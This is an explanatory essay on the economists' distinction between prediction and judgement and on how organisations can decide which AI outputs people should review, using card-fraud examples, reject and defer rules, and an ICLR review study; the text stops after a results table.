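# Prediction and Judgement: Deciding How Much People Should Review AI Output

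## What counts as prediction, judgement and review

Most decisions involve estimating how things stand or how they will turn out, and working out how much each possible result would matter. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, all at the University of Toronto, call the first prediction and the second judgement. Since 2016 they have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) makes prediction cheap and judgement more valuable. The distinction matters for review because organisations use AI to screen payments, read scans, draft contracts and write code, and don't have time to check all of it. If the machine's share of a decision ends where judgement begins, an organisation could assign its reviewers to that point and leave the rest unreviewed. Review here means a person examining an AI output, before or after it takes effect, with the power to change it.

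The argument began as a point about prices in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), where Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb compared AI with the semiconductor. Semiconductors made arithmetic cheap, which sped up accounting, moved photography from film and chemicals to computation, and raised the value of whatever people used together with arithmetic. The economists expected cheap prediction to raise the value of judgement in the same way. A draft of a formal model, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 30 December 2016, and the book *Prediction Machines* came out in 2018, with several papers published around the same time. All of these works treated judgement as something only people could do. The book's chapter *The Value of Judgment* says that machines do not provide judgement and that "Only humans do." The papers qualified this with "at present" or "at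 the moment", and a footnote in one of them allowed that machines might come to predict people's payoffs by watching them decide.

### A card payment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, distinguish prediction from judgement using the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The payment is either honest or fraudulent, and the bank does not know which. Economists call this unknown fact the state. If the bank knew the state, it would approve every honest payment and refuse every fraudulent one. An AI system can reduce the bank's uncertainty by making a prediction. It uses information the bank has, such as the pattern of past payments, to produce information the bank lacks, which here is the probability that the payment is fraudulent.

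Before the bank can decide whether a modest probability of fraud justifies a refusal, someone has to judge how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

| | The payment is honest | The payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | The sale goes through | A thief gets the money |
| **Refuse** | The bank turns away a good customer | The bank stops a theft |

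Each of the four cells has a payoff, which is how good or bad that action is in that state by the bank's own standards. Judgement means working out these four payoffs. If the bank is sure of the state, it only needs to know which action has the higher payoff in that state's column. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much higher the better payoff is in each column, because it has to weigh a possible loss in one column against a possible loss in the other.

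In the notation of decision theory, the decision-maker chooses an action x from a set X. The state is θ, and F(θ) describes how likely each state is at the outset. A prediction, or signal, s arrives and changes those probabilities to F(θ | s). The payoff of action x in state θ is u(x, θ). The best action solves

max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

The integral is an average of the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each state. For the bank it comes down to two terms. If p is the probability of fraud once the AI has scored the payment, the expected payoff of action x is

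p · u(x, fraud) + (1 − p) · u(x, honest)

The bank works this out once for approving and once for refusing, and takes the action with the higher figure. Prediction supplies p and judgement supplies u. As p rises, it reaches a decision threshold, above which refusing has the higher figure. The payoffs determine this threshold, so a bank that worries more about losing customers will accept a higher probability of fraud than one that worries more about theft.

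Better prediction does not remove the need to know u. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018) considers the limiting case of an AI that identifies the state θ with certainty. The decision-maker no longer has to average over possible states and can choose the x with the highest u(x, θ), but somebody still has to know u to do this.

### Why finding the payoffs takes work

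Textbook decision theory takes u as given. It is a theory of consistent choice that derives what a person should do from what they want and believe, but it doesn't explain where the wants come from. This is fine for many purposes. For example, an economist can study the value of better information by holding u fixed and varying the signal.

Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption. In their model, nobody knows u at the start, and finding it takes time and effort because each pair of action and state must be considered separately. They compare this with an observation by the economist Jean Tirole about contracts. A buyer and a seller could easily foresee that the price of oil might rise and tie their contract price to it, but they may never think to do so. People leave many payoffs unexamined in the same way, which is sensible when the case is unlikely to come up.

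A decision-maker can find a payoff by thinking, and the pricing paper considers two other ways. The decision-maker may learn from experience, which requires living through the state in question, and someone who always takes the safe default learns nothing about the alternative. Or the decision-maker may experiment, deliberately taking the risky action and accepting the expected loss in order to learn the payoff. By either method, a bank that refuses every doubtful payment doesn't learn what approving some of them would have brought.

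People can also exercise judgement either before or after a machine makes its prediction. In a 2017 article that the Irish Times reprinted as *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, the three economists describe programming the payoffs in advance, so that a machine can act on its own predictions. They contrast this with cases too hard to write down beforehand, where a person waits for the prediction and then assesses the payoff. If a bank can settle its four payoffs once, nobody needs to exercise judgement again at each payment. So the claim that judgement belongs to people does not by itself imply that a person should look at every case.

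### A narrower word than the everyday one

In everyday speech, good judgement includes many things that fall outside this definition, and much of what people admire in an expert is prediction. A radiologist who reads a scan is estimating a state. The 2019 chapter quotes the sort of report a machine might give instead: a mass in the liver with a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Judgement is needed to determine the payoff of a biopsy, or of doing nothing, in each of those three states. The chapter leaves open whether the radiologist or someone further along the chain is better placed to supply that judgement. Goldfarb's slides *Power and Prediction* (2022) conclude that separating the prediction from the rest of a decision can change who holds power over it.

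Reading a situation correctly also counts as prediction, even when the situation is unusual. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, host Seth Benzell raised the example of the Hong Kong protests, where crowds carried umbrellas for reasons unrelated to rain. An automatic sprinkler that used umbrellas as a sign of rain would stay off, and the plants would die. Benzell thought noticing the change of context might be a form of judgement, but Goldfarb called the mistake a prediction failure. In Goldfarb's view, the judgement is deciding whether dead plants are bad enough to justify paying for a better prediction or running the sprinkler regardless.

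Intuition can produce either a prediction or a judgement. A fraud analyst may have a hunch that a card is stolen, or a feeling that insulting a loyal customer is worse than losing the money. The conclusion to the May 2018 version of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* blurs the distinction between intuition and judgement by tying judgement to factors that are "indescribable" and that people often class as intuition or analogy. By that test, judgement stops being judgement once somebody manages to write it down. Defining judgement by payoffs works better, because a bank's view of what a lost customer costs is the same before and after someone types it into a computer.

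Discretion is permission to decide. A clerk can have discretion without ever having thought about payoffs, and a committee that has thought about them carefully may still give its clerks none. Wisdom requires more than discretion or an understanding of payoffs, because it includes having good aims. Payoffs depend on the decision-maker's own standards, so even a swindler can know his perfectly. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an essay on what happens to organisations when AI can evaluate work cheaply, links practical wisdom to acting in a way that fits particular circumstances and purposes, which goes beyond applying a general rule.

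Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since divided judgement into two kinds in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take once the state is known. In their example, a physician who has made a diagnosis can identify a treatment for it. Opportunity judgement is recognising that there is something worth starting or improving, as when a designer sees that a product could be better. Both differ from the skill of carrying the work out, such as making the diagnosis or doing the designer's calculations.

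The physician example is awkward. In the 2016 article, forecasting a treatment's effects was prediction, and weighing its risks and side effects in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and family was judgement. That older distinction is cleaner, because whether a drug works against a disease is a fact about the world, while how much a side effect matters to the patient is a payoff.

### Action and outcome

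A decision also includes an action and an outcome, which are easy to confuse with its inputs. *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates these parts using the example of home burglar alarms, more than 97% of which are false. The prediction is whether an unknown person set off the alarm. The judgement is how bad a wasted trip would be compared with ignoring a real intruder. The action is the security company's choice to send a guard, telephone the owner or ignore the signal. The outcome is what happens next, for instance that the guard finds someone in the house.

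An outcome is an event, and a payoff is the value of that event to the decision-maker. A single bad outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the decision. Most trips are wasted at these odds, but the company may still be right to send guards if burglary is costly enough. The company can still use outcomes as data, comparing them with its predictions to improve the system.

Judgement can also shape the prediction system. Cameras throughout the house would help to tell an intruder from a family member or a pet, but some households would rather accept more false alarms than be filmed indoors.

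### What a reviewer may be doing

Suppose the bank's AI flags a payment and an analyst releases it. The analyst may think the AI's estimate of the chance of fraud was too high. Or the analyst may accept the estimate but think that refusing this customer would do more harm than the system allows for. Or the analyst may have no opinion on either point and release the payment because the bank requires a signature on large sums. The log records the same click in all three cases, but the bank has a different reason to pay for the analyst's review in each.

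Checking the AI's prediction is worthwhile when the reviewer knows something the AI does not, or catches its mistakes, and when the correction would change the action. This part of a reviewer's work loses most of its value as AI becomes more accurate. Its value is also hard to know in advance. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) considers a law firm deciding how far to rely on a drafting assistant, and argues that human review "isn't a fixed safety multiplier". How many errors reviewers catch depends on how common the errors are, on the reviewers' workload and incentives, and on what information comes with the output. It is better for the firm to count the defects that remain under each way of working than to estimate them from the assistant's accuracy and a guessed detection rate.

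The AI's accuracy has little bearing on the work of supplying or correcting the payoffs. The law firm can use evidence about performance to estimate what will probably happen under each policy, but that evidence "can't choose the firm's loss function", the paper's term for how heavily each kind of error should count. Similarly, the automatic evaluators that Hill discusses can mark a proposal against a stated criterion, but they can't show that the criterion was the right one. Whether a person should be present at each decision depends on how much the payoffs vary between cases in ways that nobody has written down. If every wrongful refusal is about equally bad for the bank, a committee can set the figure once. If refusing a traveller stranded abroad is far worse than refusing someone buying a book, and the system treats the two alike, an analyst can improve the decision even when the fraud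 estimate is exactly right.

Authorising the action concerns who may commit the organisation. For Hill, this means asking whether the grounds are sufficient for a person or process with decision rights to go ahead. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe software that finds the relevant clauses in a stack of contracts while lawyers still make the decisions, as regulation requires. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), on software built around AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), lists the need for human authority separately from the need for contextual judgement. It includes high-stakes and irreversible actions among the cases that call for a person.

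An authoriser need not be a better forecaster than the AI. The reason to have one is that somebody should have the right to decide and be answerable for the result. An organisation can sometimes meet this need with a policy that approves a whole class of actions beforehand. According to Hill, a person's signature gives limited assurance if that person cannot see the grounds for the decision or has no effective way to intervene. *Agent-Native Applications* points out that frequent or hurried requests for approval lower the quality of review, so asking for more signatures can make review worse.

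## How better prediction changes the value of judgement

Prediction and judgement are complements if better prediction makes judgement more valuable, just as owning a printer makes ink more useful. With substitutes, having more of one lowers the value of the other. A household that buys a dishwasher, for example, has less need for someone who washes up quickly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have built several formal models of the relationship, and each includes cases where prediction and judgement are not complements. These cases affect which reviewers an organisation needs and what it should ask them to look for.

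### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always yields S. The risky action yields R in a good state and r in a bad state, where R > S > r, and the two states are equally likely. The risky action yields less than S on average, so a decision-maker who knows nothing more will choose the safe action.

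Suppose a bank can put money into government bonds, which pay 8, or lend it to a small business. The loan pays 10 if the business survives and 0 if it fails. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the loan pays 5 on average and the bank buys bonds. The bank then gets an AI system that correctly predicts whether the business will survive with probability e, and otherwise makes no prediction. If e is 1, the bank lends only to businesses that will survive and buys bonds the rest of the time. It earns 10 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 9.

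The bank needs judgement because it does not fully know what a successful loan would be worth to it. The business might move its employees' accounts to the bank, or it might compete with one of the bank's oldest customers. In the model, a hidden opportunity raises the payoff in the good state by Δ, and a hidden cost lowers it by Δ. Each has probability ρ/2, and they never occur together. If Δ is 8 and each has a 20% chance, a successful loan pays 18 with a hidden opportunity, 2 with a hidden cost and 10 otherwise.

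Without a prediction, spotting an opportunity can change what the bank does. With the opportunity, the loan pays 18 or 0, which averages 9 and beats the bonds by 1. Opportunities turn up 20% of the time, so a reviewer who spots all of them adds 0.2 per decision. Spotting hidden costs adds nothing, because the bank would buy bonds anyway.

With perfect prediction, the bank already lends whenever the business will survive. Spotting an opportunity makes the loan look better but does not change the decision, so it is worth 0. Spotting hidden costs now matters because it can change the decision. Half of the businesses will survive, and hidden costs would leave 20% of those loans paying only 2. A reviewer who notices these costs can move the money into bonds and gain 6, so spotting them is worth ½ × 0.2 × 6 = 0.6 per decision.

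For values of e in between, the two kinds of judgement are worth

spotting every opportunity: (1 − e) · (ρ/2) · [½(R + Δ) + ½r − S]

spotting every cost: e · ½ · (ρ/2) · [S − (R − Δ)]

| How often the AI identifies the state | Value of spotting opportunities | Value of spotting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0 |
| 25% of the time | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50% of the time | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Always | 0 | 0.60 |

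(One line of the printed proof leaves out the ½ in the second formula, which would give 1.2 instead of 0.6. The paper's main equation includes it.)

So prediction is a substitute for spotting opportunities and a complement to spotting costs. This result holds only if Δ is large enough that an opportunity justifies the risky action when the state is unknown, and a cost rules it out even when the state is certainly good. Agrawal and colleagues relate the result to the "bad news principle" in Ben Bernanke's 1983 work on investment. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment gains from waiting only if it might learn something that would make it drop the project.

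Many reviewers will be about equally good at spotting both. For them, prediction and judgement are complements only if S − r > 2(R − S), that is, only if the possible loss from the risky action is more than twice the possible gain. The loan meets this condition, since 8 is more than 4, and going from no prediction to perfect prediction raises an all-round reviewer's value from 0.2 to 0.6. If the bonds paid 6 instead of 8, the loan would not meet the condition, and the same improvement in prediction would lower the reviewer's value from 0.6 to 0.4.

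### Looking for reasons not to act

As prediction improves, organisations will take risky actions more often, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the valuable kind of judgement shifts from finding good news about such actions to finding bad news. For the bank, this means asking loan reviewers what could make a loan a mistake even if the business survives. Searching for more reasons to lend to a business that the AI already favours wastes their time.

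This advice depends on two features of the model. One is that the bank would choose the safe option if it had no prediction. If the bonds paid only 4, the bank would lend by default. Spotting opportunities would then be worth nothing at any level of prediction, and the value of spotting costs would fall from 0.6 without prediction to 0.2 with perfect prediction. It falls because stopping a loan over a hidden cost also protects the bank from the risk that the business fails, and perfect prediction already removes that risk. Reviewers should still look for reasons not to act, but better prediction makes this work less valuable. A bank that would approve most card payments even without a fraud score is in this position.

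The other feature is that hidden attributes change the payoff only in the good state, so the reviewer has nothing to add when the AI predicts the bad state. The model therefore leaves out cases like the traveller stranded abroad, whose payment a reviewer might rightly approve despite a high fraud score. Where refusals can be very harmful, the result is not a reason to stop reviewing them.

The calculation also treats each decision separately, though the paper has another model for people who must divide their attention among many.

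### When judgement is already good

The 2019 chapter *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* varies the quality of judgement rather than what it detects. Agrawal and colleagues again assume two states and a safe action with a known payoff, but the decision-maker now has to work out, one state at a time, whether the risky action yields R or r. Thinking delays the payoff, which makes it worth less. The chapter combines the speed of thinking and the loss from delay into one measure of the quality of judgement. At a quality of 0.9, working out one state reduces the value of the decision's payoff by 10%, and working out both states applies that reduction twice.

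Prediction helps by telling people which state they are in, so they need to judge only that one. Without it, they may spend time judging a state that never arises.

For example, let the safe action pay 7 and let the risky action pay either 10 or 0 in each state, with even odds until somebody works it out. One state has a 60% chance of occurring. The chapter's formulas then give these expected payoffs when people use the best strategy open to them:

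| Quality of judgement | Without prediction | With perfect prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.94 | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

At 0.80, thinking isn't worthwhile, and people take the safe action with or without the AI. From about 0.82 to 0.94, better judgement makes prediction more valuable, so the two are complements. Above that, better judgement makes prediction less valuable, so they are substitutes. Without a prediction, people who judge this quickly find it worthwhile to consider the second state if the risky action turns out to be right in the first. Any further improvement in their judgement therefore helps them twice, but it helps only once when they have a prediction, because they then consider only one state.

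The chapter's introduction summarises this by saying that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment isn't too difficult." This accounts for the case where judgement is so hard that nobody bothers with it, but omits the case where judgement is easiest and the two are substitutes. The chapter does give a reason to expect complements in complicated settings. Without a prediction, a person has to choose a single action to cover every state that might arise, and the more states there are, the less likely it is that one action suits them all. Judgement is then of little use until a prediction narrows the possibilities.

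The two papers also differ on which kind of AI suits a good reviewer. Suppose a designer can make a system predict the good state more often, but only by making it wrong more often. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* finds that better detection of hidden costs favours more frequent and less reliable predictions, provided Δ is at least as large as R − r. A reviewer who sometimes cancels the risky action also limits the damage from false predictions. In the 2019 chapter, better judgement makes accuracy more important than frequency. Both results can be correct because the models define judgement differently, but they don't give designers a general rule.

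### Three bands of cases

Real decisions involve many more than two states, and the AI will recognise some of them better than others. Agrawal and colleagues speculate about how people and machines would divide the work if the possible states were ranked from most common to rarest.

The most common cases come up so often that people already know the best action in each and can program it in advance. The paper explains self-driving vehicles this way. People can fairly easily describe what a car should do in a given situation, and better prediction lets the car recognise the situation.

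In the middle band, the AI can still identify the state, but the state is too unusual for anyone to have decided the best action in advance, so a person takes the prediction and works out the payoffs.

The AI cannot tell the rarest cases apart; it can establish only that a case is not one of the familiar ones. Since nobody knows which rare case they are facing, the chapter assumes that working out the payoffs isn't worth the effort. The organisation instead uses a default that does reasonably well on average, which a machine can apply as well as a person can.

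In the example with a safe payoff of 7 and judgement of quality 0.9, a case is worth 8.5 if the best action is already programmed, 7.65 if a person judges it after a prediction, and 7 if it gets the default.

In the chapter's model, the strangest cases go to the machine along with the most routine ones, although many people would expect the strangest to need a human most. The argument depends on people being no better than the AI at finding out what is going on. A fraud analyst can often phone the customer, which may reveal whether the transaction is fraudulent when the AI's data cannot. Doing so improves the prediction, but the model allows people only to supply payoffs.

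Better prediction moves both edges of the middle band. At one edge, some cases that used to get the default become recognisable, so people can usefully judge them and human work grows. At the other, every judgement people make is a chance to study what they decided and program it, which makes middle cases automatic. The chapter does not predict which edge will move faster, so in its model, better AI could mean more human review or less.

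The middle band also makes reviewers hard to manage. If nobody could specify the right action in advance, an employer can't easily set a performance target for choosing it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that firms would rely more on subjective assessments of people who do this work.

### Spotting an improvement and recognising a good result

By 2025, Agrawal and colleagues were writing about tools that help people produce things as well as make predictions. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* models someone improving a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the person needs opportunity judgement to spot something to improve. If they spot something, they put in effort, which may or may not succeed. If it succeeds, they still need payoff judgement to get value from it. In writing, for instance, opportunity judgement is used to find something worth adding, and payoff judgement to recognise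 whether the new draft works. The work ends when the person can't see anything else to improve.

An AI tool makes success more likely for a given amount of effort, or makes the effort easier. It also makes extra effort less rewarding, so people try less hard. Even so, each opportunity brings them a larger net benefit than before.

Opportunity judgement always complements the tool in this model. In the simplest version, someone who spots the next improvement with probability γ makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average. A person with a γ of 50% makes one improvement on average, and a person with a γ of 80% makes four. If the tool adds 1 to the net benefit of each improvement, it is worth 1 to the first person and 4 to the second.

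Payoff judgement complements the tool only under a condition. The net benefit of an opportunity is

p · α · (value of the improvement) − cost of effort

where p is the probability that the attempt succeeds and α is the person's payoff judgement. Being able to recognise and use a good result is worth more when good results are more common. So the tool raises the value of payoff judgement only if p is higher with the tool than without it, after people have cut back their effort. Suppose a writer produces a sound draft 70% of the time unaided. If the figure with AI is 80%, payoff judgement has become more valuable. If the writer eases off so much that it drops to 60%, payoff judgement has become less valuable, even though the saved effort may still make the tool worth using.

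The physician in the paper's example meets the condition, since diagnoses become more accurate even though the physician puts in less effort. In another example, the drop in effort exactly cancels the gain from better prediction. An organisation therefore has to measure which case it is in. It should do this after people have got used to the tool, because a trial in the first week could miss the drop in effort.

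Some evidence supports the general pattern. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) cites an experiment by Roldán Monés in a university debating competition. Generative AI made stronger debaters 12% more likely to win but made little difference to weaker debaters' chances. It helped the weaker debaters mainly with clarity, and the stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and rebuttal. The paper contrasts this with a study of call-centre workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, with little effect on experienced staff. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb interpret the difference as AI replacing a skill in the call centre but benefiting people with better judgement in the debates.

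The debating experiment did not measure judgement separately, though, so it is the economists' interpretation that rebuttal reflects judgement and clarity reflects only execution. The article also originally cited a study of AI and scientific discovery. The magazine removed the citation in June 2025, a month after MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the study's data.

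### Whether better tools hold back full automation

A fully automated system must rely on judgement that somebody specified beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it will therefore miss some opportunities and good actions that a person present at the time would have noticed. They call this the flexibility gap.

Missed opportunities add up because each improvement gives a chance to spot the next one. A person who spots the next improvement 80% of the time makes four on average, while a machine working alone that spots it 60% of the time makes only 1.5. If the person, helped by a tool, earns a net benefit of 3 per improvement, or 12 in total, the machine needs to earn 8 per improvement to match. It might do so if it were much cheaper or more consistent. But if a better tool raises the person's benefit to 4 per improvement, the machine needs about 10.7. Better tools can therefore make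 full automation less attractive, which the paper describes as a paradox.

Full automation has often been slow. AT&T took nearly a century to automate the switching of telephone calls, and automated teller machines led to more jobs in retail banking. These machines were far less adaptable than current AI systems, so their history is weak evidence of how much more flexible people will be than machines in future.

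The result also assumes that the automated system stays the same while the tool improves, but a new AI model is likely to improve both. If the system's chance of spotting the next improvement rises from 60% to 75%, it makes three improvements on average and needs to earn only about 5.3 on each, even against the person with the better tool. Whether automation becomes more or less attractive depends on which of the two improves faster.

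Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, dispute that the gap is fixed. They argue that AI agents are taking over both kinds of judgement, finding opportunities by searching through combinations of known ideas and working out the best actions by simulating what would happen. In their model, the gap closes for any task once people can reliably measure whether the result is good. The human time needed to verify results that nobody can yet measure remains scarce. A person who can judge one agent's work may not be able to keep up with the work of a hundred.

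Their model is also theoretical, and it doesn't establish how quickly the gap will close. But they question the assumption that matters most, since the paradox disappears if automated judgement improves fast enough. Their objection also changes the reason for employing reviewers. Agrawal and colleagues value people for noticing things that a machine with fixed judgement would miss, whereas Catalini and colleagues think people are needed to check the output even when the machine noticed everything a person would have.

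Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* sets a similar limit on the optimistic case. In later work with Goldfarb, he finds that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, because workers have more time for it. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can give more care to strategy. This holds as long as some essential task still needs a person. Gans considers the effect on wages less predictable once full automation becomes a credible alternative, because the worker may be contributing more than before but the employer has less need to keep them.

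## Working out which cases a person should review

Better prediction changes how valuable reviewers are, but an organisation also has to choose which cases they review. The split between prediction and judgement implies that a person should review a case when doing so reduces the expected loss by more than the review costs.

Take the bank that approves or refuses card payments. Suppose refusing an honest payment costs it 20, approving a fraudulent one costs 180, and the right decision costs nothing. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected losses are

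approve: 180p

refuse: 20(1 − p)

The expected losses from approving and refusing a payment are equal when p is 10%, which is the decision threshold. Without review, the bank approves payments below the threshold and refuses those above it, so its expected loss on each payment is the smaller of the two. This loss is largest at the threshold, where it is 18 for either action.

Now suppose an analyst can find out for certain whether a payment is fraudulent, perhaps by phoning the customer, at a cost of 3 per payment. This removes the whole expected loss, which is the smaller of 180p and 20(1 − p), so review is worthwhile when that loss is more than 3. For payments the bank would otherwise approve, p has to be above 3/180, or about 1.7%. For payments it would otherwise refuse, 1 − p has to be above 3/20, so p has to be below 85%. The bank should therefore approve payments under 1.7%, refuse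 those over 85% and review the rest.

A review doesn't always save the most where the AI is least sure. The AI is least sure at 50%, where a review saves 10. At 10% the payment is probably honest, but a review saves 18 because the occasional mistake is so expensive. If a review cost more than 18, no payment would be worth reviewing.

### Chow's rule

The rule for choosing which cases to send to a perfect reviewer is more than fifty years old. A machine that reads characters may do better to reject a character than to guess, for example when it can't tell a smudged 3 from an 8. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. As Hellman and Raviv (1970) summarise it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, the rule is to reject an item when the probability of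 its most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in the form now common in machine learning. A mistake has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system rejects a case when its highest probability is no more than 1 − c. With two classes, rejection is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time. If c is 0.2, the system rejects every case where it gives each class a probability from 20% to 80%.

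That band is symmetrical because both mistakes carry the same loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule for other measures of loss. Under the rule, a prediction is rejected when its expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting it. With losses of 180 and 20 and a rejection cost of 3, the rule gives the bank's band of 1.7% to 85%.

Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how many cases the rule can reject. Every rejected case has a minimum chance of error, so the share of rejected cases can't exceed the overall error rate divided by that minimum. If an AI would be wrong on 1% of all cases, and people review only those with at least a 5% chance of error, they will review at most 20% of cases.

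### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case. It does not account for the fact that somebody must then decide the case and may get it wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer", in which the AI learns when to pass a case on by taking account of how well the next decision-maker is likely to do. They prove that rejection with a fixed penalty is a special case of learning to defer, in which the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case.

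They give the example of an AI that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If it considers only its own uncertainty, it will pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, it would be better to use the AI's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows that, if all mistakes are equally bad and review is free, the AI should defer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the AI to be right about the case. The AI's confidence alone therefore isn't enough to decide. The AI should keep a case if it is 70% likely to be right and the reviewer 60%, but defer if it is 95% likely to be right and the reviewer 99%. The paper also allows for a cost of review. In the second example, deferring is worthwhile as long as review costs less than 4% of what a mistake costs.

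Suppose the bank's analyst wrongly clears 10% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest payments, and the bank follows the analyst's verdict. The expected loss with review is the cost of the review plus a tenth of what the two mistakes would cost:

3 + 0.1 × [180p + 20(1 − p)] = 5 + 16p

The bank should review when this is less than both 180p and 20(1 − p). The same calculation works for other error rates:

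| Analyst's error rate | Payments worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% to 85% |
| 10% | 3.0% to 41.7% |
| 30% | 6.8% to 16.2% |

The upper edge falls much further than the lower edge rises. Suppose a payment has a 60% chance of being fraudulent. If an analyst who errs 10% of the time calls it honest, the chance of fraud is still 14%. That is above the decision threshold, so the bank should refuse the payment whatever the analyst concludes and has no reason to request a review.

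Whether a person should review a case depends on their error rate for that kind of case. An analyst may be good at recognising stolen cards but bad at recognising when a fraudster has tricked a customer into paying. If a payment has a 30% probability of fraud, the bank should send it to an analyst who errs on 10% of similar payments, but refuse it automatically if the analyst would err on 30%.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI should adapt to the reviewer during training. Mozannar and Sontag show that a simple AI can do better by concentrating on the cases its reviewer finds hard, at the expense of accuracy on those it will pass on. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that reviewers are not always available. If several analysts are away, the AI has to decide cases it was trained to leave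 to them. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, instead train one model to detect fraud and another to predict whether a given analyst will be right about a given payment. Their objection seems right for a bank whose staffing changes daily, but training the AI around its reviewer makes more sense where one is always available.

### When the reviewer can learn only the payoff

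So far, the analyst has checked a fact. A different analyst might know nothing more about the fraud but be able to find out what a refusal would mean to the customer. Suppose refusing this customer costs either 5 or 35, with equal probability, so the average is still 20. Finding out which it is costs 3.

If the cost is 5, the decision threshold falls to 5/185, or 2.7%. If it is 35, the threshold rises to 35/215, or 16.3%. Between those two figures, the bank should refuse the customer who would hardly mind and approve the one who would mind a lot. The expected loss, including the review, is then

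3 + ½ × 5(1 − p) + ½ × 180p = 5.5 + 87.5p

This is lower than the loss without review only when p is between 5.9% and 13.5%, a much narrower range than for checking the facts.

The band is narrow because learning the payoff moves the threshold but not the probability of fraud. A payment with a 30% chance of fraud is above both possible thresholds, so the bank would refuse it either way and learning the payoff would be worthless. Checking the facts does change the probability. A perfect check moves it to 0% or 100%, which can change the decision from almost any starting probability. It also saves more. For a payment at the 10% threshold, a perfect check saves 18, compared with 6.75 for learning the payoff.

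How close a payment must be to the threshold to merit review depends on how much the payoffs vary. Suppose a refusal costs 5 for 95% of customers and 305 for the other 5%, who might be stranded abroad without another card. The average is still 20, but the threshold is now 2.7% for the first group and 62.9% for the second, and learning the payoff is worthwhile when the predicted probability is between 4.4% and 50.5%.

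The two kinds of review are also partly substitutes. If the bank knows for certain that a payment is honest, it should approve the payment whether refusing it would cost 5 or 305.

### Choosing which part of a case to review

An analyst can review a whole card payment, but for a long document it may be better to ask a person about some parts and rely on the AI for the rest. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing the parts, which it calls factors. An AI scores every factor, people score a few of them, and a statistical model combines all the scores to predict the overall result.

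The rule selects the factors that would most reduce the expected squared error of that prediction. Its simplest version assumes that the scores have a linear relationship with the result and selects the same factors for every case. The value of asking a person about a single factor is then

(effect on the result)² × (variance in the human score that the AI's scores can't predict)

Suppose each unexpected point on originality changes the overall score by 3 points, and the unpredictable part of the human score has a variance of 0.04. Asking about originality is then worth 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. If clarity has the same effect but a variance of 0.01, asking about it is worth 0.09.

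A large gap between the AI's scores and people's scores doesn't by itself justify asking a person to review a document. If the AI scores every document exactly one point too high, the statistical model can subtract the point. A person has much more to add when the AI gives every document the same score but people's scores vary, though that variation also has to affect the result for a review to be worthwhile.

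Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence, and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper on a ten-point scale. They used three inexpensive language models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-5-mini, the average errors were:

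| Information used | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's own overall score | 1.87 |
| Its scores on the ten aspects, combined statistically | About 0.70 |
| Human scores on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| Its scores on the ten aspects and human scores on three | 0.475 |

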